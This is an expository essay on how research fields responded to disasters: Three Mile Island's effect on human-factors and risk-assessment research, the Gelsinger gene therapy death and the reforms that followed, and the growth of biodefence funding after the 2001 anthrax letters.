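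Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser filled, and the operators also cut the emergency water. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977), an operator realised after about 25 minutes that the valve was open and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

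Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger. On February 9, 1978, Dunn, the manager of emergency cooling analysis, told the company's licensing manager that operators must keep the emergency water at full flow until it could match the reactor's heat (*Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, 1978). His colleagues debated the advice, and by March 1979 the company had not sent its customers any such instruction. The NRC had also looked into the incident at Davis-Besse without warning other plants.

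It is hard to blame the crew at Three Mile Island alone, because operators at another company had already made the same mistake when they saw the same readings. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the earlier event, made this point in the title of his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the equipment was good enough that the event would have been minor but for human failures. It traced those failures well beyond the control room, to managers, trainers, the manufacturer and the NRC. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* reprints Kemeny's story of a manufacturer's head of training who said his most important improvement had been to bar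 engineers from training operators, because he found the engineers hard to understand.

The Kemeny Commission thought that years without a serious accident had turned a belief in safety into a conviction, and that companies had come to treat compliance with regulations as proof of safety. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, it therefore recommended both strict government standards and an industry that would "set and police its own standards of excellence". It also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept all five positions and gave the chairman more power.

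### What moved after the accident

The NRC published an action plan in May 1980. It required plants to show operators the real position of the relief valve, put an adviser with engineering training on every shift, and rewrite their emergency procedures. Operators had previously needed to identify the accident to know which instructions to follow, so the procedures were useless to a crew that had misread it. Under the new procedures, they responded to symptoms such as falling pressure, whatever the cause.

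Every plant also had to review its control room, including the labels, alarms and lighting. The Three Mile Island crew had practised on a simulator that could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level during a leak. After the accident, utilities began to buy simulators that copied their own control rooms, and in 1987 the NRC made simulator tests part of operator licensing.

Formal rules on training took much longer. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to write them, but the agency relied on the industry's accreditation scheme until a court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, the final regulations appeared in April 1993, fourteen years after the accident.

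The accreditation scheme belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded in December 1979. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, examine how managers run a plant and report privately to its chief executive. The utilities accepted these inspections because another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Insurers later used the institute's ratings to help set premiums. Keeping the reports private encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the institute has improved safety.

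Human-factors research grew from almost nothing. According to NRC (1998), the agency's first programme in the subject came out of the Kemeny report and other investigations of the accident. In 1980 the NRC created a Division of Human Factors Safety and two research units. It also paid the Human Factors Society for an 18-month study, in which Hopkins, Snyder and colleagues (1982) drew up a long-range plan. Research funding rose to $1 million in 1979, $4 million in 1981 and $5.5 million in 1982, when it was about eleven times the 1978 level after inflation. The budget had barely changed from 1977 to 1978, so little of this growth can be explained by an earlier trend. Even at its peak, human factors received only 2.2% of the agency's research money.

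Probabilistic risk assessment also recovered. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and the accident combined the two. Hendrie's statement had supported wider use of the method, although a senior official recalled that the statement had a chilling effect on the staff. Given that support, the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, goes too far when he writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method was dead for two months until the accident revived it. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing risk assessment as important to licensing, new designs and the choice of research.

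### Research budgets after reactor orders stopped

The accident changed the topics of nuclear safety research more than it increased total spending. The figures below come from the National Academies and are not adjusted for inflation.

| | Fiscal 1975 | Fiscal 1981 | Fiscal 1986 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NRC research | $52 million | $209 million | $108 million |
| Idaho laboratory's share | about 40% | 39% | under 18% |
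| Universities' share | 1.6% | 4.3% | 2.9% |

The budget quadrupled between 1975 and 1981, but about two-fifths of the increase went to the Idaho laboratory, whose test reactor the NRC had decided to build long before the accident. Without the figures for the years in between, it is unclear how much of the rest came after the accident.

The cuts after 1981 show the new priorities more clearly. Over five years, the NRC's research budget halved. The agency closed the Idaho test programme, cancelled research on advanced reactors and reduced work on nuclear waste and the health effects of radiation. But it doubled its spending on risk assessment, whose share of the budget therefore almost quadrupled. It also spent more on research into severe accidents, in which the core melts. Sandia, the laboratory that did much of this work, continued to receive about $24 million a year. University research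 fell by about two-thirds.

Politics explains much of the decline. The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) found that support had fallen in each of the previous five years, as the Reagan administration tried to cut the deficit and wanted industry to do more of the work. Industry did not fill the gap. The budget of the nuclear division of the utilities' joint research institute fell from $76.9 million in 1978 to $60.9 million in 1985, both in 1985 dollars, and the division spent only about a third of its budget on safety.

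The market for reactors had also collapsed, starting before the accident. American utilities placed their last orders of the century in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. With no new applications, the NRC had less licensing work. *1987 NRC budget*, an article in the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, reported that most of that year's $26 million cut would fall on research at the national laboratories. By 1986 the United States planned to close all its large experimental facilities for research on existing commercial reactors, according to the National Academies.

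Human factors research fared worse than risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ended its programme in 1985, six years after the accident. The National Research Council's 1988 panel heard several explanations, including general budget cuts, managers who doubted the value of the research, and an assumption that five years had been enough to solve the main problems. The NRC's advisory committee objected and asked for $2–3 million a year. In June 1987, fourteen months after Chernobyl, the agency began planning a new programme.

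Risk assessment may have survived better than studies of how people work because it gave engineers numbers they could use in licensing decisions. The studies seldom produced results as easy to use. By 1987 the only human-factors research the NRC still funded was on human reliability, which supplies error rates for risk assessments.

### How far human factors entered design

In July 1980 the NRC admitted in a letter to a human-factors consultant that designers had not integrated this research into their plants. NRC (1980) promised that the new division would correct this, but most of the plants that would operate for the next thirty years were already built or under construction. Utilities could relabel switches, regroup alarms or add a display, but they could seldom afford to rebuild a control room. Since nobody was ordering reactors, there were hardly any new control rooms to design. Much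 of the effort went into procedures and training, which were cheaper to change.

Human factors did enter the standards for later designs. The NRC issued guidelines for control rooms in 1981 and a method for reviewing the design process in the 1990s. The builders of the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, had to follow that method. *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) describes how the NRC's human-factors staff still check new control rooms and modifications to old ones.

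Researchers studied management much less than they studied operators. Of the human-factors reports the NRC published between 1975 and the late 1980s, 23 dealt with qualifications and licensing and only 8 with organisation and management, although the Kemeny Commission had considered managers a large part of the problem. Researchers can test an operator in a simulator, but they have no comparable way to test a company, and utilities disliked the idea of a regulator judging their managers. It was 2006 before the NRC's routine inspections covered safety culture, which is the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice. The NRC made this change after workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid.

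### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Sociologists outside the NRC's programme studied the role of organisations. The Kemeny Commission had asked several social scientists for papers, and Charles Perrow developed his into the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties make some technologies prone to accidents that nobody can foresee. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A reactor has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

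Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, however rare they are. Better training would not eliminate them, and extra safety devices might add new ways to fail. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. He also thought that no organisation could manage such a system well, because its complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while its tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

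In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a large electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found that even junior sailors on the carriers could stop a landing if they saw a danger. When the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and praised people who reported their own mistakes. If the findings hold elsewhere, they weaken Perrow's dilemma, because people who have absorbed the same training can improvise without losing coordination.

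The two sides disagreed most about backups and learning. The Berkeley group saw overlapping checks as a source of safety, while Perrow thought they add complexity and tempt people to take more risks. The group also believed that organisations can learn from small errors. Perrow expected managers to hide errors or blame operators, because the people who run dangerous systems seldom suffer the full consequences of an accident.

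Accident records cannot easily show which view is right. Perrow gave no rate at which accidents should happen, so a long safe period does not refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its work cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried a harder test by examining the US military's control of nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental detonation, so the case looked like a success for the Berkeley view. Sagan found a series of near misses, some caused by safety measures, and found that officers had reasons to conceal such incidents. He judged that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. La Porte replied that his group had described demanding conditions for reliability and had never promised that organisations could maintain them.

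Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he supposed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that the manufacturer had known about the sequence from Davis-Besse and had failed to act. Dunn's memo supports Hopkins, since Dunn had foreseen the operators' mistake and written down the remedy thirteen months before the accident. Perrow's defenders can rightly answer that a large company receives many warnings and learns only afterwards which one mattered. But Dunn's warning followed a real event, and acting on it would have required little more than a change to the operating instructions.

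### Fukushima, 2011

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut off almost all electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Engineers already knew a lot about accidents of this kind. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had analysed a total loss of power at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant whose reactors resemble those at Fukushima, in 1981, as research turned to severe accidents.

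Fukushima was another case in which a warning did not lead to changes at a plant. The owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The wave that struck was about 14 metres high. Investigators for the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed the close relationship between the company and its regulators. Japan had let nuclear companies choose most of their own measures against severe accidents.

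Instruments and training also failed in familiar ways. In the first reactor, gauges showed the water level above the fuel after it had fallen below. The loss of power had shut valves in an emergency cooling system, but for hours managers believed the system was working. None of the operators on duty had ever actually used it.

Risk analysts had concentrated on failures that begin inside a single reactor, but the tsunami disabled several reactors at once, along with their backup equipment. An NRC task force described the agency's requirements for such extreme events as a patchwork. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power at all their reactors at the same time, and to install reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel.

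## The death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999: gene therapy research after a trial death

On September 17, 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died in a clinical trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Four days earlier, researchers had infused his liver with a modified virus carrying a gene that many of his cells lacked. His was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene therapy, which treats disease by putting new genetic material into a patient's cells. Congress held hearings on what gene therapists had done wrong, whereas after Sputnik it had called on scientists for help.

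### A growing field with few results

Researchers began the first gene transfer experiment in patients in 1989. Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH's oversight of the field, told the Senate that by February 2000 researchers had registered 372 trials with the NIH, involving more than 4,000 patients. The NIH had approved only 149 trials by 1995, so the field was growing quickly. But it had made little clinical progress, since 89% of the trials were early safety studies and only three had reached the final stage of testing. An NIH review in 1995 had found shortcomings in every available vector, the carrier (usually a disabled virus) that takes the gene into the cell.

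Federal oversight loosened as the number of trials grew. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, had reviewed and approved each trial in public. In 1997 it lost the power to approve trials because its work overlapped with that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers could then treat patients in a new kind of trial before the committee had discussed it.

### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

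Gelsinger had a deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, an enzyme that helps the liver dispose of ammonia. Without enough of it, ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. Only about half of the children born with the disorder reach age five without a liver transplant, according to Robert Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. Gelsinger had a milder form, which he controlled with drugs and a low-protein diet, although he had fallen into a coma in December 1998. He told his father that if he died, it might help doctors save sick babies.

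James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had developed the vector from an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds. His team removed two of the virus's genes so that it could not multiply and added a working copy of the gene for the enzyme. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, and the team did not expect any of the 18 volunteers to benefit. The team divided them into six groups, with doses rising from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose, about 38 trillion particles in all.

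The researchers had planned to treat dying newborns. They chose adults with mild disease instead, partly because adults could consent for themselves and partly because side effects would be hard to recognise in a dying baby. Some members of the advisory committee objected that the newborns had more to gain. Others disliked the plan to infuse the virus straight into the liver's blood supply. The committee approved the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, and the researchers agreed to infuse the virus into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to using the liver artery, but nobody told the committee about this change.

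About 18 hours after the infusion, Gelsinger became confused and jaundiced. His immune system had reacted severely to the virus. His blood began to clot throughout his body, and his lungs and other organs failed. An NIH report suggested that the dose had saturated the liver, spread to other organs and provoked a reaction to the virus's protein shell.

The other volunteer given the same dose had only passing symptoms. Researchers later mixed the virus with immune cells and a stored sample of Gelsinger's blood. The cells released unusually large amounts of interleukin-6, a protein that promotes inflammation, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*. It is still unclear why his blood had this effect.

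### What the investigators found

The trial's rules required the team to stop if a single volunteer had a severe (grade III) reaction. The FDA (2002) found such reactions in the fourth and fifth dose groups, yet the team went on to the sixth. Wilson also told the university's ethics board in August 1999 that the trial had caused no serious adverse effects.

Gelsinger should not have been in the trial, because his liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion. The FDA's letter to Wilson, which conceals the volunteers' names, described a male patient whose ammonia level was 114 micromoles three days before treatment and 91 the day before, when the limit was 70. The team had also promised to treat men only as the third member of each dose group, because men's condition might be more fragile, but it treated a man second at the highest dose.

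The consent form did not mention that monkeys had developed a dangerous clotting disorder after receiving this virus or related ones. It did disclose, unusually for the time, that Wilson, the university and a company called Genovo had a financial interest in the trial's success, but it gave no amounts. Wilson had helped found Genovo, and he and his family owned 30% of it. The company paid his institute more than $4 million a year.

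Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision, and the university called the death unforeseeable. The monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose per kilogram, and monkeys on his dose had shown only minor liver damage, so the animal results alone did not predict his death. But the university's defence does not explain why the team carried on after severe reactions in people. If the team had followed its own rule, it would have stopped the trial, at least temporarily, before anyone received the highest dose.

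In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each paid the government a little over $500,000 to settle claims that they had made false statements about the trial. Neither they nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing. Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with patients until 2010.

### The missing reports

After Gelsinger's death, the NIH requested safety data from about 70 researchers who used adenoviruses. They reported 691 serious adverse events, of which they had previously reported only 39 to the agency, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. In March 2000, the NIH raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

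The NIH required researchers to report every death or serious illness during a trial, whatever the cause, so these figures are not a count of people harmed by gene therapy. Many of the patients already had advanced cancer, and Patterson attributed most of the events to the patients' diseases, their other drugs or known side effects such as fever. Raub (2000), a health department official, told the Senate that researchers had reported properly and on time to the FDA, which had narrower requirements.

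But the FDA had to keep most of what it received confidential, while the NIH could publish it. So researchers who reported only to the FDA left their colleagues without information about reactions to similar viruses. Some of these researchers said they thought the requirement to report to the NIH had ended when the NIH stopped approving trials. Others admitted they feared publicity would frighten investors.

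### From the first halts to the new rules

The FDA stopped the Pennsylvania trial immediately. In October 1999 it halted two cancer trials that also infused high doses of adenovirus into the liver, and in January 2000 it closed every trial at Wilson's institute. In February it suspended studies connected with St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine because of possible viral contamination, which its own tests then ruled out. It also suspended heart and circulation trials at a Boston hospital.

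From March 2000, companies and universities had to give the FDA a monitoring plan before starting a gene therapy trial. In May the health department announced measures for all clinical research, including compulsory ethics training and renewed consent after a serious event. In July an NIH working group recommended that nobody enter a gene therapy trial until the advisory committee had finished its review. The NIH and FDA opened a public database of trials in March 2004.

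Some of these measures had been under discussion before the death, which drew more attention to them. In 1998, the health department's inspector general had called for closer monitoring of risky trials. On September 2 and 3, 1999, less than two weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, the advisory committee declared that reports of adverse events must not be confidential, according to the NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000).

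The reforms also relaxed a reporting requirement. In December 2000 the NIH proposed requiring prompt reports only of unexpected events that the treatment might have caused, which would bring its rules closer to the FDA's. The working group had favoured a single standard because researchers would be more likely to follow it, but three of its members had objected that a field with so many unknowns needed fuller reporting.

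### How far the field contracted

The evidence is mixed on whether Gelsinger's death stalled gene therapy research. Live Science says it did so for years, in *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), but researchers were still starting trials in 2000. Registrations with the NIH rose from 372 in February to roughly 400 in May, though researchers had probably planned many of the new trials before the death. In Britain, the number of trials tripled that year, according to Clinica's report on the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee.

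The *Journal of Gene Medicine* keeps a worldwide count of gene therapy trials. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989-2004* reported 918 trials by January 2004, and *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2012* reported 1,843 by June 2012. New trials averaged about 110 a year between the two counts, compared with about 63 a year before 2004. These totals rule out a long worldwide collapse but could hide a fall lasting two or three years. The earlier survey concluded that the setbacks of 1999 and 2002 had slowed clinical development.

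The effect on funding is harder to trace. In August 2000, eleven months after the death, a Seattle company agreed to buy Genovo in a deal that gave Wilson stock worth about $13.5 million. The stock later lost much of its value, but biotechnology shares generally fell heavily in those years, so the loss is weak evidence about gene therapy in particular. The NIH was supporting or conducting 157 gene therapy trials in early 2000, and its working group wanted more basic research on vectors.

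The number of researchers who left is also uncertain. Wilson stopped working with patients in January 2000 and his institute closed in 2002, but he kept his professorship and his laboratory. He told Scientific American that the death had triggered the field's decline but that hard times were coming anyway. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though the sceptical NIH review of 1995 supports his claim.

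### Leukaemia in the French trials

In 2000, French doctors appeared to have cured several children with severe combined immunodeficiency, a disorder that leaves babies without a working immune system. They took bone marrow cells from each child, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. A review published that November, *Gene therapy* (2000), complained that Gelsinger's death had overshadowed this success.

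One of the children developed leukaemia in 2002, and a second in 2003. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the patient's chromosomes, so new blood cells can inherit them. In the children who fell ill, the inserted gene had landed near LMO2, a gene that can promote cancer. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports five cases of leukaemia in trials for immune disorders of this kind, one of them fatal.

These cases had little in common medically with Gelsinger's death. Adenovirus genes usually stay outside the chromosomes, and his immune reaction began within hours, whereas the leukaemias took years to appear. Lower doses of adenovirus and faster reporting would not have prevented the leukaemias. The leukaemias also cast doubt on the field's clearest success, whereas the treatment in Gelsinger's trial had reached only about 1% of liver cells.

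The dates help to separate the effects of Gelsinger's death from those of the leukaemia cases. The American halts and reporting rules of 1999 to 2001 came before the first leukaemia case, so they can only have been a response to his death and the problems it exposed. From late 2002 onwards, both events could have discouraged investors and doctors. Blaming the whole difficult decade on Gelsinger's death therefore gives it too much weight.

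### New viruses and the first approvals

Researchers largely stopped using the early adenoviruses to treat the liver. Some kept working with adenoviruses stripped of all viral genes, which were less toxic and had room for longer genes, as *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes. Many others turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a smaller and unrelated virus. Both ideas already existed. Concern about toxicity in animals had already prompted work on stripped adenoviruses, and AAV had shown promise in haemophilia patients by July 2000.

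Wilson's laboratory, with a grant from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, identified 120 new forms of AAV that could more easily avoid the immune system and distributed them to 700 investigators. Researchers also paid more attention to dose. In 2003 the Pennsylvania team concluded that the toxicity of adenoviruses rises steeply with dose, that patients differ widely in their response, and that animal tests are a limited guide. AAV also caused immune problems. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* reported that doctors had halted a promising haemophilia trial after reactions to both the virus and the gene it carried.

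The FDA approved its first gene therapy, Kymriah, in 2017. It treats leukaemia with immune cells modified outside the body. Luxturna, which uses AAV to treat an inherited form of blindness, followed later that year. The number of new trials had been rising since 2013, according to Clinical Trials Arena, so the approvals reinforced a recovery already under way. AJMC's *An Updated Snapshot of Gene Therapy Clinical Trials Worldwide* (2024) reported a worldwide total of 3,900 trials by March 2023.

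### Did the delay make gene therapy safer?

The case for the delay is that the field was testing poor vectors on people faster than it was learning from the results. Patients lost little when the liver trials stopped, because the treatment hardly worked. The pause also gave researchers time to find better viral vectors, and the new rules made it harder to hide a bad reaction.

The opposing argument is that an accident can cut funding for the research needed to prevent the next one. Making a vector safer takes money, laboratories and experienced people, usually paid for by the same funders who hope for a treatment. If those funders leave after an accident, safety work shrinks too, and the field may resume years later with much the same weaknesses. Meanwhile, sick children wait longer for a treatment. Some dangers also appear only in patients. If the trials had stopped in 1999, nobody would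 have learned how often the French treatment caused leukaemia.

The evidence supports part of each argument. The reporting rules were a gain, and regulators could have introduced them without a long delay. The better vectors came from continued research, and Wilson's depended on a company willing to fund a disgraced laboratory. Safety research does not have to shrink with its field, as risk assessment showed by growing through the budget cuts after Three Mile Island, but it needs a funder who will protect it. Without a reliable yearly record of grants and investment, we cannot say how much vector research gene therapy lost.

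### The deaths of 2025

High doses of AAV can also kill. Three patients with a rare neuromuscular disorder died of liver complications in a trial in 2020, according to BioPharma Dive's *The latest developments on the gene therapy frontier*. In March and June 2025, two patients died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved AAV treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Both were already unable to walk. In July, Sarepta, which makes Elevidys, disclosed a third death, in a trial of a different treatment that used the same virus.

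The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company did so for just over a week. In November the agency required a warning about liver failure, the most prominent kind it issues, and limited the treatment to patients aged four and over who can still walk, as BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reported. The BioSpace opinion article *Balancing Safety Access in Rare Disease* argued that the July halt had needlessly denied treatment to patients who could walk, since Sarepta had found no new danger to them.

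The damage was mostly to one company, Sarepta, which cut about 500 jobs in July 2025 and moved its research away from gene therapy. Elevidys earned $898.7 million that year, but analysts expected well under $500 million in 2026, according to BioSpace's *After Sarepta’s Annus Horribilis, Elevidys Sales Expected To Continue Downward Spiral*. Other companies continued their gene therapy work, and the FDA has since approved a gene therapy for hearing loss. Sarepta is still funding one safety study of Elevidys, which tests whether rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect patients who can no longer walk. These patients make up about half of all people with Duchenne, so the company has a commercial reason to continue. It plans to release results by the end of 2026.

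## The anthrax letters, 2001: the growth of biodefence research

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that often kills people who inhale the spores. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, including two postal workers in Washington. The first letters were postmarked a week after the September 11 attacks, and officials feared that something worse would follow. Congress paid for a huge expansion of research on biodefence, or protecting people against deliberately spread disease. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters had come from a scientist in the Army's existing biodefence programme.

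### A small programme before the letters

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but the Army kept studying defences against such weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Civilian agencies took more interest after a Japanese cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1999 the government began to stockpile medicines for an attack, but civilian research remained small. In fiscal 2000 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that studies infections, spent $33 million on biodefence, less than 2% of its budget.

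The table shows NIAID's spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2005 come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), and the later ones from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), which defines the category slightly differently. By this time fiscal years ran from October to September, so fiscal 2001 ended days before doctors diagnosed the first case.

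| Fiscal year | Biodefence | All other NIAID research |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 |
| 2006 | 1,604 | |
| 2007 | 1,624 | |
| 2008 | 1,633 | |
| 2009 | 1,681 | |
| 2010 | 1,316 | |

Biodefence spending grew by 27% in fiscal 2001. At that rate it would have reached about $68 million in 2003, so the earlier trend explains almost none of the increase. Most of the rise came in 2003, too late to explain the 2002 jump in the publication data. The table excludes a further $371 million that NIAID received in 2003 for biodefence buildings.

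Accounting explains part of the fall in 2010. NIAID received $304 million that year from a Department of Homeland Security account, according to NIH (2011), and the figure in the table probably omits this money. But that account was empty by 2011, and biodefence spending stayed near $1.3 billion until 2014. Unless NIAID moved some of the work into another category, the programme had shrunk by about a fifth.

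### How the money reached laboratories

In February 2002 NIAID began asking panels of experts what it should fund. Their plans divided pathogens into three categories. Category A contained the most serious threats, such as smallpox and anthrax, and the other two contained agents that were harder to use or likely to do less damage. NIAID then issued calls for research on these agents and set money aside for them. Its director, Anthony Fauci, told scientists to apply before Congress had passed the 2003 budget, as Agres reported in *NIH to Scientists*. Several hundred researchers attended a meeting in Washington to find out when and where the money would arrive, according to Agres's *US biodefense budget*.

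NIAID's total budget rose by $1,368 million in fiscal 2003, the first large increase. NIAID's budget tables show that only 18% of the rise went to research project grants, the usual award for a scientist's own proposal. Another 32% went to contracts, under which the agency specifies the work. Construction received 27%, and NIAID's own laboratories received 13%.

NIAID also paid for ten regional centres, each a group of universities and other institutions, and for a network of secure laboratories. It planned two national laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, with space for work at Biosafety Level 4, the strictest level of containment. Another 14 to 17 regional laboratories would work at lower levels. These buildings took years to become useful. Opponents of the Boston laboratory fought it in court, and it did not receive final approval for Level 4 research until 2017.

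Congress approved Project BioShield in 2004 to attract drug companies. A company that developed a smallpox drug would have almost no customers in normal times, so the government set aside $5.6 billion and promised to buy suitable products for its stockpile. Companies received most of the money on delivery, which protected taxpayers if a product failed but left small firms to find money for development.

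The largest early contract showed both effects. The government agreed to pay $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. It cancelled the contract in 2006 and kept $877 million. That left it without a new vaccine, and by 2011 it had spent about $690 million from the fund on the older one. By 2013 the government had also moved about $2 billion out of the fund, judging by the transfers that Sell and Watson list. Most of it went to an agency that supports products too early in development for the government to buy.

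### Did other microbiology lose out?

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists told the director of the NIH in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005) that biodefence was diverting money from research that mattered more to public health. All of them had served on the NIH's microbiology review groups or had received grants through them, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), so they knew the field well but also had an interest in the outcome. Later, 77 scientists who worked at the NIH itself joined the criticism, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

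The signatories counted grants that had passed through four review panels. Their second period was eight months shorter than the first, so the table's last column compares grants per year.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
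| Model organisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Model organisms, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, are species that many laboratories study to learn how cells work. Correcting for the shorter period reduces the losses but doesn't remove them.

NIAID had two more serious objections. First, the four panels reviewed only some of the relevant proposals. The number of panels reviewing its grants on how bacteria function rose from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004, so some of the missing grants may have gone through other panels. Second, the signatories had searched grant summaries for the names of pathogens, and a summary can mention plague even if the project has little to do with it.

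NIAID responded with budget figures showing that its spending outside biodefence rose by 52% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of the NIH's non-biodefence spending. This comparison is a fairer test of whether other research lost money than the signatories' count, because it covers the whole institute and accounts for growth in the NIH's total budget. It suggests that biodefence money was added to the institute's other funds. NIAID also argued that the government had already decided to spend the money on biodefence and would otherwise have given it to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. This argument served NIAID's interests, but it is plausible because Congress approved the money for a specific purpose.

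However, NIAID's figures for other research include HIV, allergy and immunology, so growth in those fields could have masked a decline in basic bacteriology. NIAID listed several infections on which its spending had risen between 2000 and 2004, but the NIH's non-biodefence budget rose by 48% over the same years. Spending on tuberculosis research rose much faster than that budget, by 105%. Spending on research into the bacteria behind sepsis and hospital infections rose at about the same rate, by 49%, and spending on malaria research rose slightly more slowly, by 40%.

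Counting grants instead of dollars makes the signatories' complaint look stronger. NIAID's non-biodefence project grants increased by about 180 a year between 1996 and 2000. At that rate, there would have been about 4,070 in 2005. NIAID instead expected to support 3,280, plus 887 biodefence grants, for a total of 4,167. The total was therefore close to the earlier trend, but biodefence accounted for nearly all the growth after 2000.

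That comparison probably sets too high a standard for the later years, because Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and growth slowed sharply afterwards. NIAID blamed the fall in other grants after 2003 on rising costs, and its figures partly support this. The average non-biodefence project grant rose from about $367,000 in 2000 to $495,000 in 2005, so the same money paid for fewer grants.

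Neither side published a fair count, which would follow grants for basic bacteriology through every review panel and compare their yearly growth with that of the rest of the NIH. Miller set out both sets of data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and found no clear picture. The evidence is against a large transfer of money away from other infections. A loss of people from work on model organisms is more plausible, because a microbiologist who takes up plague has less time for anything else. NIAID did not deny that such researchers had moved, but replied that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease.

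### Pivots and relabelling

NIAID supported 95 biodefence project grants in 2001 and expected to support 887 in 2005. Universities could not have trained that many new specialists in four years, so most of the recipients must have come from related subjects or already been doing similar work. This fits Myers's finding that researchers closest to a topic are the most likely to apply for money to study it.

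So many researchers applied for the reserved biodefence money that it hardly improved their chances of getting a grant. In fiscal 2004, about 26% of biodefence applications to NIAID succeeded, compared with 24% of other applications.

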